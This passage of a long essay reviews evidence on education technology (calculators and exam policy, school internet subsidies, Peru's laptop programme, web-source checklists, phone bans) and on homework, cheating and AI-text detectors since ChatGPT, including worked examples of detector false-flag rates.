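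A larger gap in the research is that most of Ellington's studies tested pupils immediately after the lessons, and too few tested them again later to support any conclusion about what they remembered. If calculators did harm that took several years to appear, most of these studies would have missed it.

An English experiment comes closer to a long-term test. In the Calculator-Aware Number project of the late 1980s, primary schools built their teaching of number around the calculator. Kenneth Ruthven later compared project pupils who had used calculators throughout primary school with pupils from schools outside the project. The project pupils understood arithmetic better and were more fluent in it. They also used calculators less often and worked more in their heads.

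Ruthven attributed the difference to how the schools taught. Teachers in the project schools had encouraged children from an early age to invent their own mental methods and had taught them to break numbers up, so that 47 + 38 might become 40 + 30 and 7 + 8. They also expected children to decide when to use a calculator. In the other schools, daily "quickfire" drills gave children the idea that mental arithmetic was something to do fast or give up on.

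The project changed the whole way of teaching number, so Ruthven's comparison cannot isolate the effect of the calculator. The project's organisers described their curriculum as much more than an ordinary one with calculators "bolted on", and warned that it needed careful planning. A school that only handed out calculators could not expect the same results.

Hodgen and colleagues concluded from this evidence that primary pupils should use calculators regularly but not every day, and that secondary pupils should have freer access so that they learn when not to use them. The Education Endowment Foundation passed this advice on to schools. This sensible advice came 42 years after the price of a calculator fell to $8.

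### Exams as the control point

Schools had little control over calculators at home, but exam boards could decide whether pupils brought them into the exam room. The boards' rules also affected lessons, because teachers prepare pupils for the exam they will sit.

The College Board, an American non-profit, runs the SAT, a university admission test, and Advanced Placement (AP), a programme of university-level courses with exams for high-school pupils. Before the board decided on its calculator policy, the Educational Testing Service, which develops tests for the board, polled university mathematics departments. *A Survey of the Use of Hand Calculators and Microcomputers* asked how their first-year students used calculators and whether pupils should be allowed to use them in the board's exams.

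*Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use* (Morgan and Stevens, 1991) then gave trial AP Calculus exams to nearly 7,000 pupils from more than 400 high schools. The first section had 40 questions that did not need a calculator, but about half of the pupils could use one. Having a calculator made a substantial difference on only three questions. The second section needed a calculator, and everyone could use one.

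Morgan and Stevens also found reasons for caution. Pupils whose calculators could draw graphs or take derivatives did better on both sections than pupils with ordinary scientific models. Some of the gap may have come from stronger pupils owning better calculators, but the gap was still an obvious worry for an exam board. The questions that needed a calculator were also relatively harder for girls.

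In 1995 the College Board made graphing calculators compulsory for the AP Calculus exam. Time magazine reported that the rule covered 121,000 pupils, and that any who came without a calculator had to sign a waiver promising not to challenge their scores. Some teachers had asked for compulsory use on grounds of fairness. Countryman and Wilson (1991), in *Living in a Mathematical World*, argued that optional use favoured pupils who could afford a good calculator. They said that if the exam required one, school districts would have to provide it, as they already provided safe sports equipment. The exam committee gives a similar reason in the College Board's *AP Calculus*. It says it can write an exam for any level of technology, but the exam cannot be fair if pupils' machines differ too much.

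In its course description, quoted in Andrews University's *AP Calculus Requirements*, the College Board told schools to use graphing calculators regularly but also to teach basic pencil-and-paper techniques. The current exam tests both. Under the board's *Calculator Policy* (2025), the multiple-choice and written sections each have one part that requires a graphing calculator and one that forbids it.

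The mathematician W. Stephen Wilson objected to the requirement on mathematical grounds, arguing in *Advanced Placement Calculus is not College Calculus* that the questions were contrived so that pupils would need the machine. On that view, the exam partly tests whether teachers have taught pupils to press the right buttons. The 1991 experiment could not settle this objection because Morgan and Stevens did not compare how much calculus pupils learned with and without calculators. They measured how calculators changed exam scores, which is useful for designing a fair exam.

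The SAT began allowing calculators in 1994 but did not require them. Bridgeman and colleagues (1995), in *Effects of Calculator Use on Scores on a Test of Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 70 SAT questions to pupils from 275 high schools and let a random half use calculators. Boys and girls benefited about equally, as did white, Black and Asian American pupils, while Latino pupils gained slightly more. These results gave the College Board some reassurance about fairness. However, when calculators were allowed, pupils who routinely used them in class tests had an advantage, so schools that kept calculators out of lessons now put their pupils at a small disadvantage.

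Bridgeman and colleagues also found that calculators made some questions better measures of mathematical reasoning and others worse, so test writers had to check each question. Dorans and Lawrence (1994), in *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, studied how to keep scores comparable when calculators had changed the difficulty of some questions.

American exams have since become more permissive. The digital SAT allows a calculator throughout its mathematics section. In 2027 every AP exam that permits calculators will have one built into the testing software, according to the College Board's *What is the calculator policy for digital AP Exams?* This largely removes the advantage of pupils who can afford a good calculator, though pupils who have practised with the built-in one will still have an edge.

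In England, by contrast, the government removed calculators from 2014 in the main mathematics tests that pupils take at the end of primary school, aged 11. Until then, pupils could use a calculator in one of the papers. Elizabeth Truss, then an education minister, argued that children were using calculators before they were confident in arithmetic, and pointed to high-scoring countries that restricted their use.

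The TIMSS comparison for Year 5 and Hembree and Dessart's result for grade 4 gave Truss some support. But the international figures could not show that calculators caused the lower scores, and the pupils in Ruthven's study had done well with them. The evidence best supported moderate calculator use by young pupils, with good teaching. Schools can still teach this way when the test excludes calculators, but busy primary schools have little reason to spend time on it. The decision seems to have owed more to a political view of what primary mathematics should be than to research on how calculators affect it, and the same is true of NCTM's call for calculators from kindergarten on.

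The AP and SAT decisions had a better basis, because researchers ran experiments on the exams themselves. But the researchers tested narrower questions than the public was asking.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

People who favour AI in schools often bring up the calculator. When the College Board republished Countryman and Wilson's article in 2023, it added an introduction about the "Great Calculator Panic" and said that readers could replace "calculator" with "ChatGPT" to get a current defence of AI. Everill thinks the analogy is strained. She points out that calculators became acceptable only after decades of argument, and that teachers and manufacturers shaped the device that schools eventually used.

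Calculators and chatbots also do very different amounts of the work. Countryman and Wilson give the example of a school that has to transport 391 pupils in buses with 29 seats. A pupil has to see that the problem calls for division, divide 391 by 29, and realise that 13.48 means 14 buses. A calculator does only the division, while a chatbot can solve the whole problem from a photograph of the worksheet and explain its working if the teacher asks for it.

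Some calculators come closer to this. An NCTM publication describes calculators that can solve algebraic equations, differentiate and integrate, and says they reopened the question of how much pupils should do on paper. But the pupil still has to turn the problem into an equation. John Egsgard, NCTM's president, made the same point about simpler machines in 1977, saying that people needed the basics to make a calculator do what they wanted.

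A calculator is also easier to check than a chatbot. It gives the same answer every time, and a pupil who can estimate will notice most keying errors. For example, 391 divided by 29 is roughly 400 divided by 30, or about 13, so an answer of 134 must be wrong. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days, and some of its mistakes are fluent and plausible. A pupil has to know something about the subject to spot an error in, say, an essay on the causes of the First World War.

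According to Everill, the technology in the TI-84 Plus, a graphing calculator common in American schools, has not changed since 2004. Its maker, Texas Instruments, found that teachers did not want it to advance as fast as computers, partly because they would have had to keep rewriting their lessons. A study of the TI-84 Plus can therefore stay relevant for decades, but an AI company may replace the model behind its chatbot while researchers are still studying it.

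Exam boards could also control calculators easily, because an invigilator can see what is on the desk and a basic calculator has no internet connection. Everill argues that schools still use old calculators because they keep the internet and AI out of the test. Supervision can keep chatbots out of an exam room too, but not out of the essays and coursework that pupils write at home.

Even so, the calculator studies are a useful guide to how researchers should study AI. Hembree and Dessart found an effect more than four times as large on tests with calculators as on tests without them, so AI trials need unaided tests too. They also reported results by grade, which revealed harm in grade 4 that an average for all ages would have hidden. An AI tool could likewise be harmless for 16-year-olds who already write well but bad for 11-year-olds who are still learning to write a paragraph, so a trial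 with one age group is weak evidence about another.

Ruthven's results also suggest that the teaching that accompanies a tool can matter as much as the tool. American mathematics teachers had been asking since the 1970s for training in when to use calculators, and in 2000 NCTM still left that decision to each teacher. Many did not know how to fit calculators into their lessons. A district that introduces a chatbot without training its teachers is likely to leave many of them with the same problem.

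A more practical idea from the exams is to test pupils both with the tool and without it. The split AP Calculus exam gives pupils a reason to learn both how to use a graphing calculator and how to do calculus without one. An English department could have pupils write one essay by hand in class and let them use a chatbot for another.

They also show how a rule can become hard to reverse. England could drop calculators from its tests for 11-year-olds fairly easily, because it had allowed them in only one paper and primary schools had gone on teaching written arithmetic. AP Calculus, by contrast, required them, and publishers adapted. According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), the team behind one calculus textbook responded to the 1995 rule by recruiting Dan Kennedy, a teacher who had experience with graphing calculators in the classroom and had chaired the AP Calculus committee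 until the year before. A requirement like this can become as entrenched as the car in Collingridge's example.

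## The internet and mobile phones: adopted first, restricted later

The College Board paid for experiments while it was deciding how to allow calculators in its exams. Governments prepared much less before paying to connect schools to the internet, and economists tried to work out afterwards what pupils had gained.

### E-Rate and the filter law

The US Congress created the E-Rate subsidy in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. It gives schools and libraries discounts of 20% to 90% on telephone and internet services, with the largest discounts for the poorest schools. Telecommunications companies fund the programme and pass the cost on to their customers.

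In 2000, Congress added a condition to the E-Rate discounts that schools get for internet access. Under the Children's Internet Protection Act, a school that takes the discounts must filter out obscene images, child pornography and other images harmful to minors, have an internet safety policy, and monitor what pupils do online. The school certifies that it has done this, but it doesn't have to show that pupils learn anything from the connection, or even that teachers use it. Schools later used the filters to block chatbots too.

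Nobody running the programme was therefore obliged to find out whether it helped pupils learn. In *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, the economists Goolsbee and Guryan (2006) estimated that by 2000–01 California's schools had about 68% more internet-connected classrooms per teacher than they would have had without the subsidy, but found no significant effect on test scores. They explain in Education Next's *World Wide Wonder?* that they chose California partly because no other state had kept comprehensive records of school computers and internet access from before E-Rate.

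Goolsbee and Guryan's data covered only the first few years, and schools may need longer to learn how to use a new technology. They checked for this and found "no evidence whatsoever" that subsidised schools were getting better at it in the short run, as quoted in a Mercatus Center policy brief. In a longer study, Hazlett, Schwall and Wallsten (2019) examined every public high school in North Carolina from 2000 to 2013 and also found no gain in SAT scores from higher subsidies. By the time that study appeared, the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees E-Rate, had already doubled the programme's budget from about $2 billion a year to $4 billion, citing the experience of a single North Carolina school district.

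These results fit neither approach well. A strict regulate-first authority that waited for higher test scores would have kept the internet out of California's classrooms for years, and few people would now want schools offline. But adopting it early doesn't seem to have helped much either. Reich writes in *What past education technology failures can teach us about the future* that there is no evidence that the first countries to connect their classrooms did better in economic growth, educational attainment or well-being.

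### One Laptop per Child

One Laptop per Child, a project from MIT's Media Lab, aimed to give every child in poor regions a computer. The team announced a "$100 laptop" in 2005, but governments paid about $200. Peru took 902,000 laptops, more than any other country, which comes to about $180 million at that price. Each laptop cost nearly half of what Peru spent on a primary pupil in a year.

In *Technology and Child Development*, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012) ran a randomised trial of Peru's laptop programme in 319 small rural primary schools, of which 209 received laptops and 110 did not. Most of the laptops arrived around August 2009, and the researchers tested pupils about 15 months later. By then the laptop schools had 1.18 computers per pupil, against 0.12 in the others. The effect on maths and language scores was 0.003 standard deviations, or practically nothing. Pupils with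 laptops scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on tests of general cognitive skills, such as abstract reasoning. That is about five months of normal progress, but a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen.

The laptops' logs help explain the result. They show that children spent much of their time on word processing, games, music and recording sound and video. The machines had little software for maths or language, and teachers had no clear guidance on which activities suited which lessons. Reading habits did not change, even though each laptop held about 200 books and only 26% of the comparison pupils had more than five books at home.

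Peru measured the programme's effects very well but had no rule for acting on the results, which came out in February 2012, after most of the money had been spent. The government had also decided that the comparison schools would join the programme once the study ended in 2011, so the findings don't seem to have determined whether it grew.

*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether gains appeared once teachers had got used to the machines, using about ten years of records from another 531 schools in the same original lottery. It found no significant effect on academic performance, on completing primary or secondary school, or on going to university. It also found some evidence that slightly fewer pupils in the laptop schools moved up a grade each year. An earlier version (2024) puts that drop at one percentage point, and reports that the laptops could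 have raised second-grade scores by at most 0.05 standard deviations in maths and 0.03 in reading.

Pupils became much better at using the laptops but not the internet, which the machines generally lacked. This group did not show the apparent gain in cognitive skills. In their 2026 summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, Cueto and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is often using technology well rather than obtaining it. Teachers in the laptop schools were more likely to have had training, but their digital skills were no better than other teachers'.

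A child who received a laptop at age six in 2009 was 22 when the long-term results appeared. By then, Peru had also handed out a million tablets during the pandemic, between 2020 and 2022.

One study of internet access in Peruvian primary schools is more favourable to technology. The 2024 version of the laptop study cites this research by Lakdawala and colleagues, which found that second-graders' scores were 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations higher a year after their schools gained access, and 0.06 to 0.11 higher after five years. The internet study was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the laptop trials. If it is right, though, a one-year pilot can miss a benefit that takes time to build, just as it can miss a harm that develops slowly.

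### Checklists for judging websites

Once pupils were online, teachers had to show them which websites to trust. Reich started teaching this to history pupils in 2003. The usual method was a checklist such as the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose). Pupils looked for citations, proper formatting and an "about" page. Teachers told them to avoid Wikipedia and to trust addresses ending in .org or .edu over those ending in .com. Reich says this approach seemed reasonable and informed by evidence at the time.

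In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) observed 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they completed web tasks. One task was to compare articles on bullying from two American medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the profession's main body and has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred members and broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. However, it has an official-looking logo, an .org address and articles full of references.

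Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Historians often judged both sites reliable, and most of the students preferred the College. Wineburg and McGrew also scored each person's assessment of the College's site from 0 to 2. The fact-checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16.

The fact-checkers barely read the site. One left after eight seconds, searched for the College's name and learned from Wikipedia how the group began. Wineburg and McGrew call this **lateral reading**, which means leaving a site to see what other sources say about it. "Fact-checkers did nothing of what we tell kids to do," Wineburg told Poynter (2017). A checklist keeps pupils on the page, studying features that its owner controls.

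The study was small, and two of the historians worked much as the fact-checkers did. Wineburg and McGrew also didn't teach anyone a checklist and then test them. They showed that experts do without checklists and that bright students are misled by surface features, which falls slightly short of showing that checklists fail. The evidence that lateral reading works is more direct. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021), high-school teachers gave six one-hour lessons on it over three months. The 271 pupils in those classes improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 pupils in ordinary classes. An Education Week column by the leader of Wineburg's team describes a Canadian study in which seven hours of teaching increased pupils' use of such techniques sixfold.

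An experiment with six hours of lessons and 500 pupils is small enough that schools and universities could have run one in 2003, before they had taught the checklists to millions of people. Some discovered the gaps in students' skills through routine testing instead. In TeachLab's *The Homework Machine*, the web-literacy specialist Mike Caulfield tells Reich that a university-wide evaluation showed that many students didn't know how to identify the site they were looking at.

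Old advice also stays in use after evidence has turned against it. In *Teaching Students to Doubt the Machine*, Yang and Lackie (2026) surveyed 80 library web pages on AI literacy and evaluation and found that the methods offered still included CRAAP, along with lateral reading.

Reich uses the episode as a warning about AI. Consultants and international organisations already say which AI skills pupils need, and Reich thinks they have about as much evidence as the CRAAP test had when it was new. Good evidence will probably take a decade or more. Until then, Reich wants schools to experiment more boldly in some subjects than in others. Reich admires a film-making course in California whose teacher lets pupils use AI for everything from scripts to technical design, but would be far more careful in ninth-grade English.

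Reich also suggests an easy check, in which a science teacher who starts allowing AI feedback compares the new lab reports with a pile from about 2022. This is much better than nothing, but the teacher would still need to test pupils without AI to tell whether they had learned more.

The checklist story is a good argument for testing lessons about AI before every school adopts them. It does little to support restriction, because schools gave bad advice about a useful technology, and keeping pupils off the web would not have improved that advice.

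### From tolerance to bans

Reich thinks that by 2035 people may see AI the way they see the web, as worth having in schools despite its risks, or the way they now see phones. Schools have changed their minds about phones more than once. New York City banned them from its schools for years and lifted the ban in 2015. That year, 67% of Americans aged 13 to 18 had a smartphone, and by 2021, 88% did.

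Restrictions then spread quickly. About a quarter of countries had banned phones in schools by 2023, and by 2026 more than half had passed laws limiting them. Florida adopted the first statewide ban in the United States in 2023. By spring 2026, at least 37 states and the District of Columbia required districts to ban or restrict phones, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Five Things to Know About Largest Cell Phone Ban Study*. Figlio and Özek (2026) report that almost two dozen states had passed "bell-to-bell" bans, which cover the whole school day.

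Legislators had little evidence about the effects of phones in schools. For the most part, neither the schools that had let phones in nor the states that were now removing them had measured those effects. "The available evidence is largely people's hunches," the economist David Figlio said in Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch* (2025). Florida's legislature extended its ban to the whole day in elementary and middle schools in 2025, the same year that Figlio and Umut Özek released the first study of the original ban's effects.

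### What the bans changed

The best-known early study supported bans. Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy (2016) asked English schools when they had banned phones and compared exam results before and after. Scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations on average and by about 0.14 among the lowest-achieving pupils. But these bans date from 2012 or earlier, when phones offered fewer distractions. A similar study in Sweden found no academic effect. Researchers in Norway found better grades for girls and less bullying, and studies in Spain and Rio de Janeiro also found gains in test scores.

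*The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) examines a Florida school district, one of the ten largest in the United States, that went beyond the state's law on phones and required pupils to keep them in their bags all day. Every school had the ban, so Figlio and Özek had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they used phone-location data to measure how much activity at each school dropped on teacher training days, when pupils were away. A large drop meant that pupils had been using their phones a lot, so the ban should have changed more at that school. This method probably understates the ban's effects, because schools with little phone use had the ban too.

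Figlio and Özek estimate that suspensions rose by 12% in the first year, once the district began punishing pupils who broke the rule. In-school suspensions of Black pupils rose by about 30%. Most of the increase disappeared in the second year, although it persisted in middle and high schools. Test scores improved by 0.6 percentiles overall, mainly in the second year. Unexcused absences also fell, which may explain nearly half of the test gains in middle and high schools.

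*The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) is the largest American study. It examines lockable Yondr pouches, which nearly 5,000 schools were using by 2026. Pupils seal their phones in the pouches when they arrive and unlock them when they leave. Allcott and colleagues compared changes in results after schools adopted the pouches with changes over the same years at similar schools without them. They published their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out flattering results later.

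The pouches restricted phone use. Teachers reported that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. Phone signals on school grounds, including those from adults' phones and phones nobody was using, fell by about 30% by the third year. The effects on pupils were more mixed.

| Outcome | Figlio and Özek: one Florida district | Allcott and colleagues: schools with pouches |
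|---|---|---|
| Suspensions | Up 12% in the first year, then mostly back down | Up about 16% in the first year, then back down |
| Test scores | Up 0.6 percentiles | No change on average; up about 0.9 percentiles in high schools, slightly down in middle schools |
| Attendance | Fewer unexcused absences | No change |
| Pupils' well-being | Not studied | Down 0.2 standard deviations in the first year, up 0.16 by the second year after it |
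| Online bullying and attention in class | Not studied | No clear improvement |

The high-school gain is 0.024 standard deviations, or a little over a month of school by the OECD's rough rule that 0.2 is a year of learning. Across all the schools, Allcott and colleagues could rule out an average gain above 0.008, or about seven school days. Pupils may have replaced their phones with other distractions, such as laptops or classmates. Phone activity also fell less in middle schools, even though they too had the trouble of enforcing a new rule.

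Most of the schools that bought pouches already had some rule about phones, often one that teachers enforced as they liked. The study therefore measures the effect of moving from a loose rule to a strict one, and the effect of moving from no rule to a strict one might be larger. The results also cover no more than three years after adoption. The improvement in well-being is promising, but the data for later years come only from schools that adopted pouches early, and these may differ from the rest.

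In England, however, Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) found that mental well-being was about the same at schools that restricted phones and schools that allowed them. They compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 20 restrictive schools and 10 permissive ones. Pupils at the restrictive schools used their phones less during school hours, but not significantly less over the whole day, which makes sense because school rules don't apply at home. Since the researchers looked at the schools only once, they could not tell whether a school had restricted phones because its pupils were already struggling.

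Phone bans reliably reduce phone use in class. They lead to more punishments for a year and may improve pupils' well-being afterwards. Any gain in test scores is small.

### Did schools act too late?

People who want to restrict AI in schools often say that authorities waited too long to act on phones and social media. When New York City announced its AI moratorium in September 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani thanked the state's governor for paving the way by restricting phones and social media in schools. State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former maths teacher, said evidence of harm had existed for more than a decade before the state banned phones in 2025, and was glad the city was "not waiting a decade again", according to the New York City Mayor's Office transcript *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). Norway also banned smartphones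 in schools before it limited AI, according to South China Morning Post's *Norway enacts near AI ban for junior school pupils* (2026).

The comparison between phones and AI is appealing partly because phones also reached pupils without schools deciding to buy them, and their makers gained from keeping children's attention. Between 2009 and 2019, the share of American adolescents with depression nearly doubled, from 8.1% to 15.9%. Many parents and teachers feel that they watched this happen and did nothing.

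But Brisport overstates how clear the evidence was. Many more teenagers became depressed as smartphones spread, and heavy users tend to be more anxious, but neither fact shows that smartphones caused the harm. Figlio and Özek, who found benefits from Florida's ban, describe the rigorous evidence on whether smartphones caused the decline as "scant and mixed". For most of the ten years, authorities had no good studies of school bans, so they were not ignoring proof, but they did little to get such studies.

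The delay in restricting phones also seems to have done little measurable harm to learning. If phones in class had badly damaged pupils' education, taking them away should have raised scores by more than a percentile. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because the studies cover teenagers who had grown up with phones and still had them at home. A ban that began before pupils formed the habit might have had a larger effect.

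The delay also did not make phones impossible to remove. Schools that had allowed them for years cut their use in class by about four-fifths, and suspensions returned to normal a year or two later. Few lessons depended on phones, so teachers could lock them away and teach as before. Schools might drop a chatbot that pupils use on the side just as easily, but they would find it harder to drop one that they use to mark essays and plan courses.

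AI might also damage learning more than phones did, because a chatbot can write the essay that a phone would only distract a ninth-grader from writing. That is a reason to worry about AI sooner, but it is based on what chatbots do, and the history of phones in schools adds little evidence for it.

The history of phones supports measuring early more strongly than banning early. If a state had picked 100 schools at random in 2012 and locked up the phones in half of them, it could have had two years of results by 2014. Instead, after most of the laws had passed, economists had to estimate the effects from location signals and a phone-pouch company's sales records.

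## Homework and assessment since ChatGPT

A ninth-grader who writes an essay at home practises planning and writing, and the teacher finds out how well the pupil can do both. Maths homework has the same two uses, and so does coursework that counts towards a qualification. If a chatbot writes the essay, the pupil gets no practice and the teacher learns nothing about the pupil's ability, although the essay may be better than usual.

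When British exam boards issued their first guidance on chatbots in 2023, Booth noted in FE Week, an education newspaper, that there were already reports of schools scrapping homework for fear of cheating. Yet in surveys, American high-school pupils reported about as much cheating after ChatGPT as before. Researchers had to look at what pupils did to find out whether they were practising less.

### What happened to maths practice

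*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. Some ALEKS problems are plain text, such as a word problem about mixing two solutions. A student can paste one into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Others require students to read a graph and move parts of it on the screen, so there is no text to paste. A change in teaching or in the students should affect both kinds of problem, whereas chatbots should mainly save time on the plain-text problems.

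The researchers examined 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025. After ChatGPT came out, time spent on graph problems stayed stable, but older students spent much less time on word problems. The table shows the change relative to graph problems over the following eleven quarters.

| Students | Change in practice time on word problems |
|---|---|
| Grade 5 | No detectable change |
| Middle school | −9.0% |
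| High school | −31.3% |
| College | −26.9% |

To test whether students had simply become more efficient, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at a placement test on the same platform. More than 400 American colleges use the test to assign new students to maths courses, and students sit it either under supervision or at home. At home, the time they spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. Under supervision it did not change, though it should have fallen there too if students had become faster at solving word problems.

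The study also compared correct answers, using only questions the software had assigned at random. Under supervision, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, while at home they rose by 85%. If 80% of answers had been right before, a 25% fall in the odds, from four right answers for each wrong one to three, would lower that share to 75%. An 85% rise would raise it to 88%. A college that looked only at the tests taken at home would have concluded that its new students were getting better at word problems.

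The result on learning is less certain than the result on time. It rests on 6,698 supervised answers, and the data are compatible with a fall of 2% to 44% in the odds of a correct answer. The practice records and the placement tests also come from different groups of students, so Rismanchian and colleagues could not check whether students who copied exercises later gave wrong answers. They did not observe AI use directly. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform. Still, AI use would push supervised and unsupervised results in opposite directions, which a weaker year group or a change in the curriculum would not do.

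A study of more than 26,000 Chinese secondary pupils found a similar split. According to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*, six months after pupils first used AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had dropped by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear, so a school that checked those results after one year would have underestimated the damage. The findings rely on pupils' own reports of when they started using AI, and on the assumption that the scores of users and non-users would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

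### Prohibition

The simplest response is to ban AI for homework. A ban requires few resources and makes the school's expectations clear to pupils, but someone has to notice when they break it.

Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading tested whether markers would notice exam answers written by AI (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). They invented 33 students and submitted GPT-4's answers under their names in unsupervised online exams for five psychology modules. The markers, who did not know about the test, raised no concerns about 94% of the AI scripts and on average marked them about half a grade band higher than real students' scripts. The study covered only one subject at one university, but GPT-4 was much weaker than the models pupils use now.

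School network blocks do not keep pupils off AI, since many teenagers who meet one switch to their own device. The International Baccalaureate, whose diploma pupils take in many countries, decided against a ban, calling it "an ineffective way to deal with innovation". Curtin University in Western Australia tells staff that prohibiting AI in unsupervised work is "inadvisable", because nobody can reliably detect its use. An unenforced ban also puts honest pupils at a disadvantage, because they spend longer on their homework and may get lower marks for it.

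### AI detectors

Many teachers tried to enforce the rules with AI detectors, which estimate whether AI wrote a text. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers used detectors regularly.

Many early detectors relied on how predictable a text's words were. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, but so do people writing in a second language with a limited vocabulary. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on essays by American eighth-graders and on essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors were almost perfect on the American essays. On the 91 TOEFL essays, their average false positive rate was 61%, and at least one detector flagged 89 of them, according to Liang's *Computational Approaches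 to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer.

The best detectors have improved greatly since then, but quality still varies. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that only Pangram could keep false flags below 0.5% without losing accuracy. Free open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to a 2025 BFI brief on the study, which has the same title.

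Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial AI-text detectors on 495 passages that people had published before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught nearly everything that AI wrote from a simple prompt. They missed between 10% and 18% of the passages that AI wrote with samples of an author's work and instructions to imitate the style.

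General chatbots can now detect AI text too. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used 9,687 English texts written by people. Pangram flagged none of these as AI, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Both caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. One of the authors works for Pangram, but the Gemini result suggests that accurate detection no longer depends on one company's product. It also supersedes the claim in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, published in January by Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), that chatbots cannot recognise AI text.

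Bassett and colleagues' main objection, that teachers cannot check whether a detector is right about a given essay, still stands. Researchers can measure a detector's errors on texts from before ChatGPT because they know that people wrote them, but a teacher does not know this about a new essay. Pupils who read a lot of AI text may also start to write like it. Teachers often try to confirm a flag by looking for typical AI phrases or running a second detector. Bassett and colleagues consider this circular, since honest pupils use those phrases too and detectors can share the same faults. They also reject confessions as proof that detectors work, because pupils may confess under pressure.

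Detectors are also unreliable on text that a person wrote and AI improved. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on the summaries of 642 academic papers. Neither flagged any original from 2013 to 2015. After AI rewrote the summaries to improve the prose, they flagged between 38% and 80%, depending on the detector and the period. But when the researchers put AI rewrites through software designed to disguise AI text, the detectors caught fewer than 4%. A pupil who openly uses AI to polish an essay could therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who uses such software to cheat.

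The texts were published summaries rather than school essays, and the AI did more than correct their grammar. The detectors were arguably right, since AI had chosen much of the final wording. But a teacher has to decide whose ideas a text contains and whether the help broke a rule, and the detectors could not show either.

### What a flag proves

Suppose a school receives 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 200. Its detector catches 80% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

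| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI essays | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest essays | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Total | 176 | 824 | 1,000 |

Of the 176 flagged essays, 16 were written without AI, or one in eleven. If the school punished every flagged pupil, it would punish 16 innocent pupils and still miss 40 who had used AI.

The proportion depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all essays that AI wrote. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000, the same detector would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag about 20 honest ones, so most of its flags would be false. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* repeats a calculation by Bassett and colleagues for a better detector, which catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The chance that AI wrote a flagged essay still ranges from under 50% to over 95%, depending on how many students use AI, which the school does not know.

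False flags also add up over a school career. If a pupil writes 20 honest essays, and each has a 2% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is:

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

A third of honest pupils would face at least one false flag. This calculation assumes that false flags on a pupil's essays are independent, but a detector may react to something in the pupil's style. In that case, fewer pupils would be falsely flagged, but those who were would get several flags, and a teacher could easily mistake the repetition for proof. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that the false positive rate in real applications is also higher per applicant than per essay, because applicants submit several essays.

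The best detectors produce far fewer false flags. If 1,000 pupils each wrote 20 honest essays, a detector with a 2% error rate would produce about 400 false flags. At the rate Desai and colleagues found for Gemini 4 Carbon, about one in 10,000, it would produce two. Pangram would charge about $7,500 at its standard price to check 20,000 essays of the length typical in that study. A teacher who uses a free detector may get error rates closer to those of 2023.

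A school could also use a detector to estimate the share of essays written by AI, without accusing any pupil. In the first example, the detector flagged 17.6% of essays. A school that knew the detector's two error rates could calculate from that figure that AI wrote 20%. It could repeat the estimate after changing its rules to see whether the share rose or fell. These estimates would be rough, because the detector's error rates on the school's own pupils' writing might differ from those in published tests.

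### Why some universities switched detectors off

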